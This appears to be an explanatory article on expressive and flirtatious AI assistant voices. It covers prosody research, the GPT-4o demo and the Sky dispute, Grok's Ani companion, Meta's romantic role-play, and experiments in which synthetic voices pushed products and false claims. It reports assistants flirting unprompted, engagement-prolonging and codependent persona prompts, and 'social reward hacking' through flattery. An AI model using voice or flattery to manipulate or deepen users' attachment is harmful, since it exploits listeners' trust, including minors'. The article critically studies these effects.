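# Manipulative, flirtatious and emotionally exploitative voices in AI assistants

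## What is vocal delivery, and how does an AI assistant acquire it?

Vocal delivery is how someone says something, as opposed to the words they use. A receptionist with a long queue might say "I'm glad you came back" at an even pitch and a steady pace, and the visitor would hear it as a courtesy. Someone else might take an audible breath, say the same words softly, slow down on "glad" and laugh a little at the end. That listener would probably think the speaker had missed them.

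ChatGPT, Gemini and similar AI assistants have a voice mode, which lets users talk with them aloud, and the voices can now laugh, hesitate and go quiet. Critics have called some of these voices flirtatious, and researchers have asked whether an expressive voice makes people too attached to a machine. Judging these concerns requires knowing which effects come from the delivery and which from the words, but the way companies build these assistants often makes the two hard to separate.

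### How a voice comes across as warm, confident, urgent or intimate

Most of the difference between the two readings is prosody: the pitch movement, rhythm, stress, loudness and speed of speech. Timbre is the quality that distinguishes two voices with the same pitch and loudness. It depends partly on anatomy, but speakers also vary it from moment to moment by making the voice breathier, tenser or harsher. Vocal delivery also includes sounds that aren't words, such as laughs, sighs, breaths and the "um" before an awkward answer. These can convey a lot by themselves. *Acoustic analysis of clients’ expression of self-compassion, self-criticism, and self-protection*, a study of therapy sessions, cites an experiment in which actors expressed 22 emotions, including compassion, without words, and judges tried to identify each one.

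*The Sound of Emotional Prosody* (Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell, 2024) reviews nearly three decades of research on which sounds go with which emotions, and concludes that the mapping is still unclear. The study it starts from, published in 1996, examined 29 acoustic features across 14 emotional states. It found profiles for several of them: boredom was low, quiet and slow, sadness was quiet and thin, and hot anger was high and bright. For happiness and interest, which a friendly assistant presumably needs most, the study's statistical models fitted less well or gave no clear profile. Later researchers analysed 3,000 minutes of recordings from around the world and found that the mapping varied between collections. The patterns for particular qualities are therefore tendencies, and some have much better evidence than others.

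Evidence on warmth comes from an earlier experiment described in *Motivating tones to enhance education* (Paulmann and Weinstein, 2025), in which trained speakers said the same sentences, such as "It is time to go to school now", either supportively or as pressure. The supportive versions were quieter, slower and less forceful, but average pitch did not differ consistently. *Good vibrations* (Kamiloğlu, Fischer and Sauter, 2020), a review of 108 studies of positive emotion in the voice, found that happy voices, by contrast, are generally loud, with high and variable pitch. An assistant can therefore sound friendly in two nearly opposite ways, warm or cheerful, and an instruction to "be friendly" doesn't specify which.

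The cleanest experiment is on confidence. In *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021) used software to randomly vary the pitch, loudness and duration of recorded nonsense words. Each of 20 French speakers heard 880 pairs and picked the version that sounded more certain; in another session, a week apart, they picked the one that sounded more dishonest. Falling pitch sounded both more certain and more honest, and the sound patterns behind the two judgements were very similar. Because the words meant nothing, listeners could judge only the voice, which shows that a speaker can sound honest without claiming anything. In a follow-up, Goupil and colleagues told listeners that the speaker might be trying to deceive them. Judgements of certainty didn't change, but listeners now disagreed with one another about honesty.

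Earlier work summarised by Goupil and colleagues links doubt to pauses, fillers such as "um", and rising pitch. A synthetic "um" gives the listener the same cue, whether or not the system's answer is meaningfully uncertain.

The evidence on urgency is thinner, and the closest of it concerns stress. *Assessing effects of vibroacoustic stimulation compared to a guided mindfulness meditation* describes stressed speech as higher, louder, tenser and more variable in pitch, and predicts that a relaxed speaker's voice will be lower, flatter, quieter and breathier. A listener who hears the stressed pattern has some reason to think that something needs attention, though stress is not quite the same as urgency, since a salesman can hurry a customer while feeling calm.

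Listeners are good at recognizing intimacy in a voice, but how they do it is less well understood. *Mate assessment based on physical characteristics*, a review of research on attraction, cites a study in which untrained people could tell from very short clips of phone calls whether the caller was speaking to a friend or a romantic partner. Softness and breathiness are plausible cues, but a supportive teacher also speaks softly and a relaxed speaker may also sound breathy, so the same sound can seem comforting in one conversation and flirtatious in another.

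### Where delivery gets decided in the two designs

The older way to build a talking assistant is to run three programs in sequence. A speech recogniser turns the user's speech into text. A language model, the same kind of system that runs a written chatbot, writes a reply. A text-to-speech system reads the reply aloud. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes ChatGPT's Standard Voice Mode as working this way.

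A plain pipeline loses the user's tone at the first step, so a tearful "I'm fine" and a breezy one reach the language model as the same two words. At the last step, the text-to-speech system has to work out pitch, pace and pauses from the written reply, so the language model affects delivery only indirectly, for instance by adding an exclamation mark. Engineers can give the text-to-speech system more guidance. *PRISM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype whose language model outputs a target emotion and an intensity between 0 and 1 along with the reply. The text-to-speech system converts these into settings for how strongly the voice should vary, with higher intensity producing more variation. It still produces the delivery, but engineers can read and change the labels and numbers that direct it.

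A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio within a single network. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an early and widely used example, the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which responded to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person in conversation. The model receives the user's speech as sound, including its tone, and generates its answer piece by piece, with each piece depending on what came before. It produces the words and their delivery together, so there is no finished script for another component to perform and no setting that shows in advance how the model will say a word such as "glad". Zhang and colleagues, who are arguing for a pipeline of their own, regard this as a weakness because such models treat prosody and emotion as implicit features, without any intermediate step that a person could interpret.

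A researcher using a text-to-speech system can keep the text fixed, change the voice, and attribute any difference in the listener's response to delivery. This is harder with a speech-to-speech model, because asking for a warmer voice will usually make the wording warmer too.

Both speech-to-speech models and pipelines can adjust their tone to emotion in the user's voice. A speech-to-speech model receives the user's audio directly, but a pipeline needs extra parts to do this. PRISM, for example, labels the user's emotion, measures speaking rate, pauses, loudness and fillers, and passes a written description to the language model. It answers hesitant users in a gentler voice, with short pauses after punctuation. It estimates how certain the user sounds using a rule of thumb, a weighted sum of speaking rate (55%), absence of pauses (25%) and absence of fillers (20%).

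### What a developer can change

A developer first chooses whose voice to use. OpenAI made ChatGPT's preset voices with voice actors, and casting determines much of the timbre before any training begins. The recording session then shapes the manner of speaking, since the same actor can read the same lines briskly or tenderly. A system that learns from the recordings will tend to pick up whichever reading the developer kept.

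While refining GPT-4o, OpenAI used the selected voices as "ideal completions", or examples of the output the model should learn to produce. The system message (the standing instructions a model receives before the user speaks) contained a sample of the chosen voice, and the example answers used that voice as their base. OpenAI also ran a separate classifier during conversations, which cut off the audio if the speaker no longer matched the preset voice, because in rare cases during testing the model had started to imitate the user's voice. The classifier checked only who seemed to be speaking, so a preset voice could have turned seductive and still matched.

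Preference training adjusts a model towards outputs that people, or an automated judge, prefer in comparisons. OpenAI described this step for GPT-4o only in general terms, as aligning the model to human preferences. If raters listen to pairs of answers and tend to prefer the more affectionate reading, the model will become more affectionate without anyone having asked for it. Phang and colleagues raise a broader concern they call "social reward hacking", where a model exploits social cues such as flattery or mirroring to get better ratings from users.

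These standing instructions, which developers usually call the system prompt, are the easiest thing to change because they require no retraining, and a few sentences can be enough. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial with 981 participants, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, that compared an "engaging" and a "neutral" version of Advanced Voice Mode. The two versions were configured identically except for a few sentences at the end of the default prompt. The engaging prompt asked for a "delightful, spirited, and captivating" personality that expressed its feelings openly and reflected the user's emotions. The neutral one asked for a "formal, composed, and efficient" personality that kept an even tone whatever state the user was in. Participants in both groups got one of the same two preset voices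 at random.

Fang and colleagues state that the prompts changed the content of the replies as well as the vocal expression. This was almost inevitable, since telling a model to express its feelings openly affects what it says as much as how it says it. The trial can therefore compare two personalities, but it can't isolate the effect of tone of voice. The same limit applies to any study that sets tone through this kind of prompt.

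Users have less control over vocal delivery than the developer. They can ordinarily pick a preset voice and write custom instructions about how ChatGPT should respond. Phang and colleagues found that, among heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, emotional content was about as common in the conversations of people who had written custom instructions as in those of people who had not. The classifiers behind this result used text transcripts, so they would have missed a softer voice that a user had asked for and got. Custom instructions may therefore have more effect than this result indicates.

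### Flirtation, reliance and dependence

Flirtatious delivery is hard to define acoustically. Pitch is the obvious candidate, but the findings on it conflict. *Vocal Parameters of Speech and Singing Covary* states that women lower their voices when speaking to attractive men, while *Human Vocal Attractiveness as Signaled by Body Size Projection* states that they raise them for men they find attractive. *Your Cheatin’ Voice Will Tell on You*, a study of whether listeners can detect infidelity from a voice, calls the research on what makes a female voice attractive contradictory. A workable definition has to rely on listeners' judgment instead. Delivery is flirtatious if people who hear it would take it as a sign of romantic or sexual interest, even where the words alone would not suggest any. The drawback is that the answer depends on who is listening and on what came earlier in the conversation.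 This definition also doesn't settle whether the flirting is manipulative, which is a separate question about how influence works on a person.

Anthropomorphisation is the attribution of human traits to a machine, as when a listener believes an assistant has feelings or intentions because of its voice. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that GPT-4o's audio might heighten this risk, and discussed it together with emotional reliance. Developers use that term, fairly loosely, for a user's attachment to an assistant that may displace other support or relationships. OpenAI was concerned that people might form social relationships with the model and feel less need for human company, which it thought could benefit lonely people but also harm healthy relationships.

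Emotional dependence is narrower than reliance, because researchers attach a score to it. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, it meant distress at separation from the chatbot and a felt need for it, which participants rated on a questionnaire from 1 to 5. The concept comes from research on relationships between people, and its criteria include an "intense longing for partner". Someone who talks to the assistant every evening instead of ringing a friend could fit the developers' description of reliance and still score low on dependence. Most people in the trial scored low, and the average after a week of use was 1.45, so an effect of voice on dependence would have to appear as small changes near the bottom of the scale, or among the few people who started higher.

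## Why were flirtatious AI voices criticised?

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 with a live demonstration and a set of videos, and much of the reaction concerned how the assistant spoke to OpenAI's staff. In one video, a female voice complimented an employee on "rocking an OpenAI hoodie". In another, it responded to praise with "oh stop it, you're making me blush", as Grantham-Philips (2024) reported in *OpenAI says chatbot voice is ‘not an imitation of Scarlett Johansson’*.

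Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson collected more examples. The assistant was helping someone with an algebra problem during the live event when it said, "Wow, that's quite the outfit you've got on." In a video about dressing for a job interview, it giggled when the employee put on a silly hat. The presenters did ask for some of the performance, including "more drama" in the voice, but the remark about the outfit surprised the audience. Bloomberg News, which had reporters there, called the tone "flirtatious".

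Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted only the word "her" on X that day. *Her* is a 2013 film in which an introverted man falls in love with an AI operating system voiced by Scarlett Johansson.

### What listeners were reacting to

The words of the hoodie remark are barely flirtatious, and a shop assistant could say the same thing. Olson heard them in "a coy woman's voice", so her objection was mainly to the delivery, and the giggling was purely a matter of how the voice sounded.

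The line about blushing is different because it reads as flirtation even in print. A Reddit user quoted in BGR's *This Is The Dumbest GPT-4o Complaint I've Seen* called it "incredibly fake and disingenuous", since an AI doesn't blush. That objection would still apply if a flat, robotic voice read the line. Much of the problem with the outfit remark was the context, because people don't expect a maths tutor to comment on their clothes.

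All these listeners judged the voice by ear, from a few short clips in which the words and the delivery changed together. 404 Media's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o Isn’t ‘Her,’ It’s ‘Metropolis’* described "a warm, demure female voice, with a hint of flirtation" and noted that OpenAI had carefully controlled and scripted the demos. The reactions show that many people found the voice flirtatious, but they can't show how much of that came from its tone rather than its words.

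### The dispute over Sky

Another complaint was that Sky, one of five preset voices ChatGPT had offered since September 2023, sounded like Johansson. Some users thought so, and Johansson agreed. In a statement reported by Fortune (2024), she said she was "shocked, angered and in disbelief" at a voice "so eerily similar to mine", and she took Altman's post as a hint that the likeness was deliberate. Altman had asked her the previous September to voice ChatGPT, and she had declined. He had told her that people would find her voice comforting, according to *Statement from Scarlett Johansson on OpenAI's use of the Sky*. OpenAI paused Sky on 19 May, after her lawyers had written to the company twice.

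OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) gives the company's account. Its casting directors called for actors on 10 May 2023, received more than 400 submissions in under a week and made an initial list of 14. OpenAI chose five and recorded them in San Francisco that June and July. On 11 September 2023, Altman first spoke to Johansson about becoming a sixth voice. He approached her team again on 10 May 2024, three days before the demonstration.

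The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* is the main independent check of OpenAI's account. OpenAI supplied the documents, but the Post also interviewed casting directors and the agent of the actor who voiced Sky. It listened to brief recordings of the actor's first voice test, in which her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. The agent, who spoke anonymously, said that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film to the actor.

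This is good evidence that OpenAI neither cloned Johansson's voice nor told someone to imitate it, but weaker evidence about why its staff liked this particular actor. Popular Science's *OpenAI pulls ChatGPT voice that’s totally ‘not an imitation of Scarlett Johansson’* pointed out that Altman had called *Her* his favourite film. However, Joanne Jang, who led work on how OpenAI's models behave, told the Post that Altman was travelling during much of the casting and was not closely involved.

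Jang thinks the two voices sound nothing alike, though the Post's article acknowledges that they share "a breathiness and huskiness". Breathiness can also suggest intimacy, so the same quality may have made Sky sound both familiar and intimate to some listeners. Withdrawing Sky dealt with the likeness, but GPT-4o could presumably still giggle in its other voices, so the withdrawal did very little for people who disliked the flirtatious manner.

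Before the demos, OpenAI had considered what ChatGPT should say about romance. Jang and a film director hired by the company prepared an answer to "Will you be my girlfriend?", in which ChatGPT described itself as "a cheerleader not a participant" in romantic matters. In its published casting criteria, OpenAI asked for a voice that was "warm, engaging, confidence-inspiring, charismatic", but set no similar limit on how tender or coy it could sound.

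### Servility and gender

Desi Lydic, a correspondent on *The Daily Show*, said that GPT-4o was "clearly programmed to feed dudes' egos" and that "you can really tell that a man built this tech." UNESCO, the United Nations' culture and science agency, had made a similar criticism of earlier assistants in its 2019 report *I'd Blush If I Could*, named after the reply that Apple's assistant Siri gave to users who called it a bitch. According to HuffPost UK's *People Are Asking Alexa Depressingly Sexist Questions*, Apple kept that reply from 2011 until April 2019, then replaced it with "I don't know how to respond to that".

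In a report quoted by Digital Trends, UNESCO accused Apple and Amazon of building assistants that "greet verbal abuse with catch-me-if-you-can flirtation". It also objected that most assistants sounded like young women by default and obeyed every command, however rudely the user gave it. UNESCO thought this would teach people to see women as docile and eager to please. MIT Technology Review's *Female voice assistants fuel damaging gender stereotypes, says UN study* describes UNESCO's recommendation that companies stop making assistants female by default and explore voices that sound "genderless".

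GPT-4o's expressive speech extended this older complaint to the assistant's tone. The programmer Simon Willison linked to an earlier article in *Why your voice assistant might be sexist* and mentioned both the "flirty, giggly female voice" and the new ability to interrupt it. Gizmodo's *People Are Going to Fall in Love With the Flirty GPT-4 Omni* also noted that women complain of male partners who talk over them, whereas the assistant never objected to being interrupted.

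The parallel with Siri isn't exact, since GPT-4o talked about blushing in reply to a compliment and Siri did so in reply to abuse. Lydic's guess about who built it is also doubtful, at least for the choice of voices. UNESCO had linked the problem to a shortage of women in technical jobs, who made up 12% of AI researchers and 6% of software developers. But Jang ran OpenAI's voice project and made another woman, the chief technology officer Mira Murati, its sole decision-maker. Women can also reproduce stereotypes about women, so this weakens Lydic's explanation more than her description of the result.

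UNESCO's remedy would also solve only part of the problem. A male or neutral default voice would stop companies from presenting the obedient helper as a woman, but the helper could still flatter people or flirt with them.

### Condescension, attachment and accuracy

John Gruber, a technology writer quoted by BGR, disliked the voice in the same demonstration for a different reason. He found it "too cloying, too saccharine", like a kindergarten teacher addressing her pupils, while Olson had found it "strangely seductive". Both objected to the tone, but making the voice less seductive could still leave Gruber feeling patronised.

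One criticism was that users could become emotionally attached to the assistant. Gizmodo predicted that people would "literally fall in love with GPT-4o", and gave several reasons. Speech is more intimate than text, and near-instant replies make the exchange feel like a phone call. The assistant laughed at a joke and said "That's so sweet of you", and many people have nobody in their lives who does either. It also never gets frustrated. A lonely person might come to prefer it to human company, which takes more effort, and end up more isolated.

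Gizmodo cited Replika, a companion app, as evidence that people grow attached to chatbots. When an update changed the app in 2023, its users were distraught, and many felt they had lost a friend. But Gizmodo called that chatbot "much more primitive", so the episode also suggests that people can become attached without a voice like GPT-4o's. 404 Media noted that people had been in long, devoted relationships with virtual companions well before the demo. It was therefore unclear in May 2024 how much an expressive voice adds, although OpenAI later raised the same concern in its GPT-4o System Card.

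Olson suspected that OpenAI had a commercial motive. She wrote that ChatGPT's user growth had been stagnating and that a charming assistant might keep people coming back, much as Facebook's algorithms had kept people scrolling by promoting outrageous posts. This was her inference, as OpenAI hadn't answered her questions about why it had given the model so much more personality.

Olson also thought the charm distracted from accuracy. GPT-4o was only slightly ahead on the main AI benchmarks of the time, and it still made mistakes on important tasks in early tests. This criticism of OpenAI's priorities would apply to any feature that took effort away from reliability. She offered no evidence that the warmer voice made the answers worse, or that listeners were more likely to overlook errors because they liked the speaker.

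### The case for the expressive voice

BGR's writer thought the complaints were overblown. OpenAI had shown in the demo that users could change the voice by asking, so nobody had to put up with strong emotion. OpenAI was also trying to demonstrate expressiveness, which it couldn't have done with a flat voice. And some people want an assistant that sounds more human. Gruber partly agreed, since he suspected that OpenAI had "turned that dial up for the demo" and could easily turn it down again.

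Letting users change the voice is a good answer to Gruber's own complaint, because a listener who finds a voice cloying has every reason to change it. It works less well for attachment, because someone who is growing fond of a warm voice is the least likely to ask for a cooler one. Many other users will probably never touch the settings, so the default matters even when users can change it. The need to show off the technology doesn't explain the outfit remark very well either, because OpenAI could have demonstrated a full range of emotion without the assistant commenting on anyone's appearance.

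The argument that some people want a flirtatious voice is strongest when they have asked for one. In the demos, a general assistant flirted without being asked. Over the next two years, companies also began to offer flirtation as an option.

### Personalities that users select

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its Grok chatbot a set of voice personalities in February 2025. They included a Romantic mode and an adults-only "Sexy" mode that imitated a phone sex operator, alongside a storyteller, a professor and an "Unhinged" mode that screamed and hurled insults. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI screams louder than the competition* reports that all of them shared one voice. Techzine describes the Romantic mode as stuttering and sounding uncertain. xAI could therefore make Grok romantic without recasting it, by changing how it spoke and what it said.

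In July 2025 xAI launched Ani, an anime-style woman, and Rudi, a foul-mouthed red panda, as animated companions in Grok (Engadget, *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'*, 2025). Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok’s new companion feature* reported that Ani flirted while "strange jazzy music" played, and that both characters' voices displayed emotion. The reviewer had "never felt so uncomfortable".

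People who open Ani have chosen a romantic character, so the complaint about unrequested flirtation mostly doesn't apply, but they haven't agreed to everything the company has built around her. Common Sense Media's *Grok by xAI* (2026), a review by an American non-profit that assesses technology for families, criticised rewards that resembled gambling and notifications that drew users back to the companions. An unofficial copy of Ani's instructions, which Baoyu posted as *xAI Ani System Prompt*, describes her as "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and in a codependent relationship with the user. That text is unverified, though 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* confirms that Grok's website exposed the prompts for Ani and other characters. The prompt it quotes, for a conspiracy theorist character, specifies an "ELEVATED and WILD voice" and tells the model to keep the user engaged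 with follow-up questions. A user could easily notice the voice without realising that the questions were meant to prolong the conversation.

Critics also worried about children. 9to5Mac noted that Grok was open to users aged 12 and up, and the journalist Casey Newton found Ani "more than willing to describe virtual sex". In January 2026 Common Sense Media rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" after testing it with accounts set up as 13- to 17-year-olds. The rating also reflected poor age checks and failures in content moderation, so it is weak evidence about the voices in particular.

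Amazon has offered much tamer styles, none of them romantic. In February 2026 it gave Alexa+, its AI assistant for the home, three optional styles called Brief, Chill and Sweet, as Android Authority (2026) reported. It added a fourth, Sassy, the following month. Sweet is enthusiastic and encouraging, while Sassy is sarcastic and uses censored profanity. Amazon requires an extra security check to turn on Sassy and blocks it in children's mode.

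Amazon builds each Alexa personality style from five scales: expressiveness, emotional openness, formality, directness and humour. These mostly affect wording, and even "expressiveness" ranges from concise to verbose. Users choose the voice separately, from eight options. When someone asks how things are going, the Brief style might answer "All systems operational" and the Chill style that all systems are "in harmony", according to GeekWire's *Pick Alexa's personality*. GeekWire's writer was mainly relieved that Alexa could now be less chatty. Some users clearly want more warmth and others less, so it is hard to defend any one level as what users want.

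### Warmth and romance without a clear choice

The start-up Sesame made an unusually direct case for warm voices. In *Crossing the uncanny valley of conversational voice*, Iribe and Kumar (2025) argued that a neutral assistant is disappointing at first and "exhausting" over time. They wanted "voice presence", which makes spoken conversation feel "real, understood, and valued". Their demonstration voices, Maya and Miles, were friendly companions rather than romantic ones, and the company said it had optimised them for "friendliness and expressivity" to show the technology's potential. Gruber could only guess that OpenAI had done something similar.

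Sesame's own listening test showed that its synthetic speech could sound natural in isolation but still fit a conversation less well than human speech. Eighty paid listeners compared it with recordings of people. They had no clear preference when they heard the clips alone. When they also heard the preceding 90 seconds of conversation and had to pick the more appropriate continuation, they consistently chose the human recording.

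The public reception was mixed. Sesame's co-founder, Brendan Iribe, admitted to TechSpot that the system was still "firmly in the valley", a reference to the uncanny valley, where something almost human becomes unsettling. Dataconomy's *Sesame AI voice is so real it is unsettling* (2025) relays a parent's report that a four-year-old cried when told to stop talking to the voice. This is weak evidence, because it is one anecdote and young children cry for many reasons, but the child had not really chosen a companion as an adult user of Ani does.

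Meta's chatbots are the hardest to classify, because Meta put romance inside its general assistant. *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) describes reporters' hundreds of test conversations with Meta AI, which is built into Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, and with characters that users had created. Meta allowed "romantic role-play" with both. It had also paid celebrities, including Judi Dench, Kristen Bell and the wrestler John Cena, to use their voices, and promised to keep those voices out of sexually explicit conversations. The reporters still got sexual role-play in the celebrity voices, including when a tester claimed to be 14.

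Meta called the tests manipulative and unrepresentative, but *Meta changes AI chatbots after report* (Nusca, 2025) noted that the company didn't deny the behaviour. The testers had often asked for romance or signalled that they wanted to continue, but users could also get flirtation without asking for it. The Journal found bots that escalated quickly from an imagined walk on the beach to kissing, and one popular character that opened by joking about being "friends with benefits".

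The investigation also found some evidence that many users want such conversations. Meta's product staff had tried to steer people towards planning holidays and getting help with homework, but people familiar with the work told the Journal that "companionship", often with romantic overtones, remained the main use of the characters. This doesn't show that users want an especially expressive voice, since they could also have these conversations in text.

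Nearly all of the Journal's evidence is about what the bots said, with very little about how they sounded. The bots talked about sex as readily in the celebrity voices as in others. The problem with the celebrity voices was instead one of identity. Johansson had refused to lend her voice, whereas these performers had sold theirs on a condition that Meta's chatbots broke.

After seeing the findings, Meta blocked sexual role-play with Meta AI for accounts registered to minors and sharply curbed explicit audio in the licensed voices. Adults could still use romantic role-play. In tests shortly before publication, Meta AI often allowed it even when users said they were under age, because the new block depended on the age registered to the account.

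## Can tone change people's choices when the words stay the same?

People who complained about flirtatious assistants mostly assumed that a voice can influence listeners independently of its words. Experiments on everyday decisions give this some support, though less than the most striking results would suggest. In two studies, changing a synthetic voice changed which products, claims or meals people picked. In a third, a warmer and more human-like voice had no measurable effect on whether people accepted medical advice.

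### Why a voice might sway a decision

Even a crude synthetic voice can make people treat a computer as a social partner. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) traces this finding to the 1990s, when Nass and colleagues had people use computers that spoke in male or female synthetic voices. Users credited the machines with traits and expertise stereotypical of the voice's gender. In other early experiments, people heard personalities in talking computers and were polite to them. Gausen and colleagues argue that speech creates a stronger impression of a person than text does, even when listeners know the voice is artificial, because they automatically treat intonation, accent and emotional inflection as signs of who is speaking and what the speaker wants.

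How an assistant sounds could make its advice more or less persuasive. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kirkland and colleagues in which speaking rate, pitch and fillers affected how confident a speaker seemed. Listeners might then accept a system's guess because it sounds confident. A caring tone could also give listeners less reason to check the advice, if they take softness as a sign that the speaker has their interests at heart.

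Simply liking a voice may also affect what people choose. Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva (2024), in *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making*, draw on the psychologist Paul Slovic's theory that people consult their feelings when they form a judgement. They expect feelings to matter most in quick decisions, such as what to eat. Spoken options are also harder to compare than options on a screen, because listeners have to remember the first while they hear the second.

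None of this guarantees an effect on behaviour. Seaborn and colleagues surveyed voice research and found that the evidence on persuasion was inconsistent, although people generally like human-like voices better and often trust them more. Dubiel and colleagues mention an exception on trust, an experiment by Do and colleagues in which people found an older kind of synthetic voice more trustworthy than a lifelike one.

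Listeners may also misjudge how much a voice influences them. They might not notice a small change in the voice, or they might notice it and still believe it didn't affect their decision.

### Five voices in Mandarin

In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report by far the largest effects. (Their experiment is separate from the PRISM prototype, whose first author is also called Zhang.) They tested female synthetic voices speaking Mandarin as possible deceptive patterns, which are design features that steer users towards the designer's interest and against their own.

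The researchers made five voices with a commercial speech engine from the Chinese company Xunfei. They designed the authoritative voice to be slow and low, the friendly one to be soft and slightly higher, and the urgent one to be fast, high and loud. The emotional voice varied in pitch, and the uncertain one paused often. Each came in a normal and an exaggerated version. A neutral voice, which imitated ordinary commercial assistants, served as the baseline. The abstract mentions three intensities because it includes the neutral voice, while parts of the main text mention only two.

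The voices' names describe their sound only roughly. When Zhang and colleagues measured the recordings, the normal friendly voice averaged 225 Hz, below the neutral voice's 248 Hz, although the design called for a higher pitch. The exaggerated urgent voice was quieter than the neutral one. The results therefore apply to five specific combinations of vocal features, and a designer couldn't infer from them that, for example, lowering the pitch increases sales.

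To validate the recordings, the researchers asked 24 people to listen without any text and identify which of the six voices they heard. They were right 72% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance. They found it much harder to tell the normal versions from the exaggerated ones, and their 56% accuracy was barely above the 50% expected by chance.

For the main study, the researchers recruited 36 participants through chains of acquaintances. Their average age was 22.6. Participants used a mock website where recordings played automatically, and they responded by clicking on an option or moving a slider. In the shopping half, the voices recommended a product, urged people to buy, or tried to talk them out of returning a product or leaving a bad review. In the question-answering half, the voices promoted false claims about politics, climate or health, and participants chose between pieces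 of information or rated how much they trusted a single piece.

Zhang and colleagues used each voice only in the tasks they thought suited it. The authoritative voice, for example, recommended options but never urged anyone to buy, so the study doesn't show how well that voice would persuade people to buy.

### What the +2027.6% means

With the neutral voice, 2.9% of participants chose the product the researchers were promoting. The normal authoritative voice raised this to 35.3%, and the exaggerated version to 61.7%. In question-answering, the normal authoritative voice raised the share who chose the false option from 22.7% to 77.3%, and exaggerating it made almost no further difference. How large these changes seem depends heavily on how they are expressed.

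| | Shopping | Question-answering |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice | 2.9% | 22.7% |
| Authoritative voice | 61.7% (exaggerated) | 77.3% (normal) |
| Difference | 58.8 percentage points | 54.6 percentage points |
| Ratio | 21.3 times as many | 3.4 times as many |
| Percentage increase | +2027.6% | +240.5% |

Zhang and colleagues' abstract reports an increase of 2027.6%, which is the 58.8-point difference divided by the starting figure of 2.9%. This makes the shopping effect look more than eight times as large as the question-answering effect, although the two differ by about four percentage points. The difference in points is more useful. It means that about 59 more people out of every 100 picked the product when they heard the authoritative voice.

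In a sample this small, a single answer can also change the percentage increase a lot. A share of 2.9% is consistent with one answer out of 34. If one more person who heard the neutral voice had chosen the product, that share would have been 5.9% and the increase would have dropped to about 950%, while the difference would have fallen only from 58.8 to about 56 percentage points.

The usual margins of error support a similar conclusion. For one answer in 34, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 15%, and for a result of 61.7%, it could be from about 45% to 76%. The two ranges are still 30 points apart. So 36 people are enough to show that the voice had a large effect on this task, but not whether it multiplied sales by three or by a hundred. This was also the largest result among many combinations of voice, task and intensity, and a result picked that way tends to be partly luck.

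In question-answering, Zhang and colleagues report a separate neutral baseline for each voice they tested: 22.7% for the authoritative voice, 27.2% for the emotional and 34.8% for the friendly. The tone was neutral in all three, so something else, perhaps luck or the choice of material, produced the 12-point spread. That spread is far too small to explain the authoritative voice's 55-point gain, but it makes the friendly voice's smaller rise, from 34.8% to 55.9%, harder to interpret.

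A bigger problem is that the words may not have stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues write that they "minimally adjusted" the texts to suit the voices, and later that they adjusted both voice and text to avoid mismatches. The script for the authoritative voice may therefore have been slightly more authoritative too. Small edits seem unlikely to explain most of a 59-point difference, but it's impossible to tell how much they contributed.

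### Where a friendly or urgent tone backfired

The effects on the slider ratings were much smaller. On a seven-point scale, the emotional voice raised people's intention to buy from 3.12 to 3.76, and the friendly voice raised it from 2.88 to 3.23. The normal urgent voice raised it from 3.50 to 3.74, but the exaggerated version lowered it to 3.24. One participant said the urgency was motivating at first but then provoked resistance. When the aim was to discourage returns and bad reviews, the friendly voice helped again, raising ratings from 3.29 to 3.85.

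People were less receptive to a pleasant manner when they had to judge a factual claim. The friendly voice lowered their trust from 4.91 to 4.42, and the urgent voice from 4.78 to 3.85. Participants complained that the friendly voice sounded too casual or like a sales pitch. Zhang and colleagues conclude in their final summary that urgent tones boost compliance in question-answering, which doesn't match these figures.

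But the same friendly manner had made people more likely to select a false claim when they chose between several. The emotional voice had an even larger effect on that task, raising selection from 27.2% to 81.8%. One possible explanation is that an expressive voice makes a claim stand out without making it more believable. People who have to pick a claim may go with the one that stood out, but they have more reason to ask whether a claim is true when they have to rate it on its own.

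Zhang and colleagues also emphasise that participants didn't suspect anything, even though they could tell the voices apart. Afterwards, they identified them with 76% accuracy. In interviews, depending on the task, between 14 and 22 of the 36 participants said that the voice had mattered, and six said that it often outweighed the content. The interviewers had asked about the voices, which may have prompted some of these answers. Those who had noticed the voice changing put it down to the normal style of shopping assistants or news reports. They knew that the tone affected them, but it didn't occur to them that someone might have chosen it to influence them.

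### A preferred voice and a choice of meals

Dubiel and colleagues found almost the reverse. Their participants' choices seemed to follow the voice, but the participants themselves gave it little credit.

They first asked 50 listeners to rate three male American voices. One was Amazon's Joey, an older type of voice that joins fragments of recorded speech. The other two came from a neural network that imitates human speech much more closely. Listeners found both neural voices easier to understand, more enjoyable and better suited to suggesting meals.

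A new group of 101 people then heard descriptions of four pairs of meals and picked the more appealing meal from each pair. ChatGPT wrote the descriptions, most about ten words long, and the researchers matched the meals in each pair on points such as whether they were vegetarian. For 73 of the participants, Joey described one meal and a neural voice described the other. The neural voice described the first meal in a pair for some people and the second for others, so a tastier meal couldn't consistently favour one voice. The other 28 participants heard Joey describe every meal.

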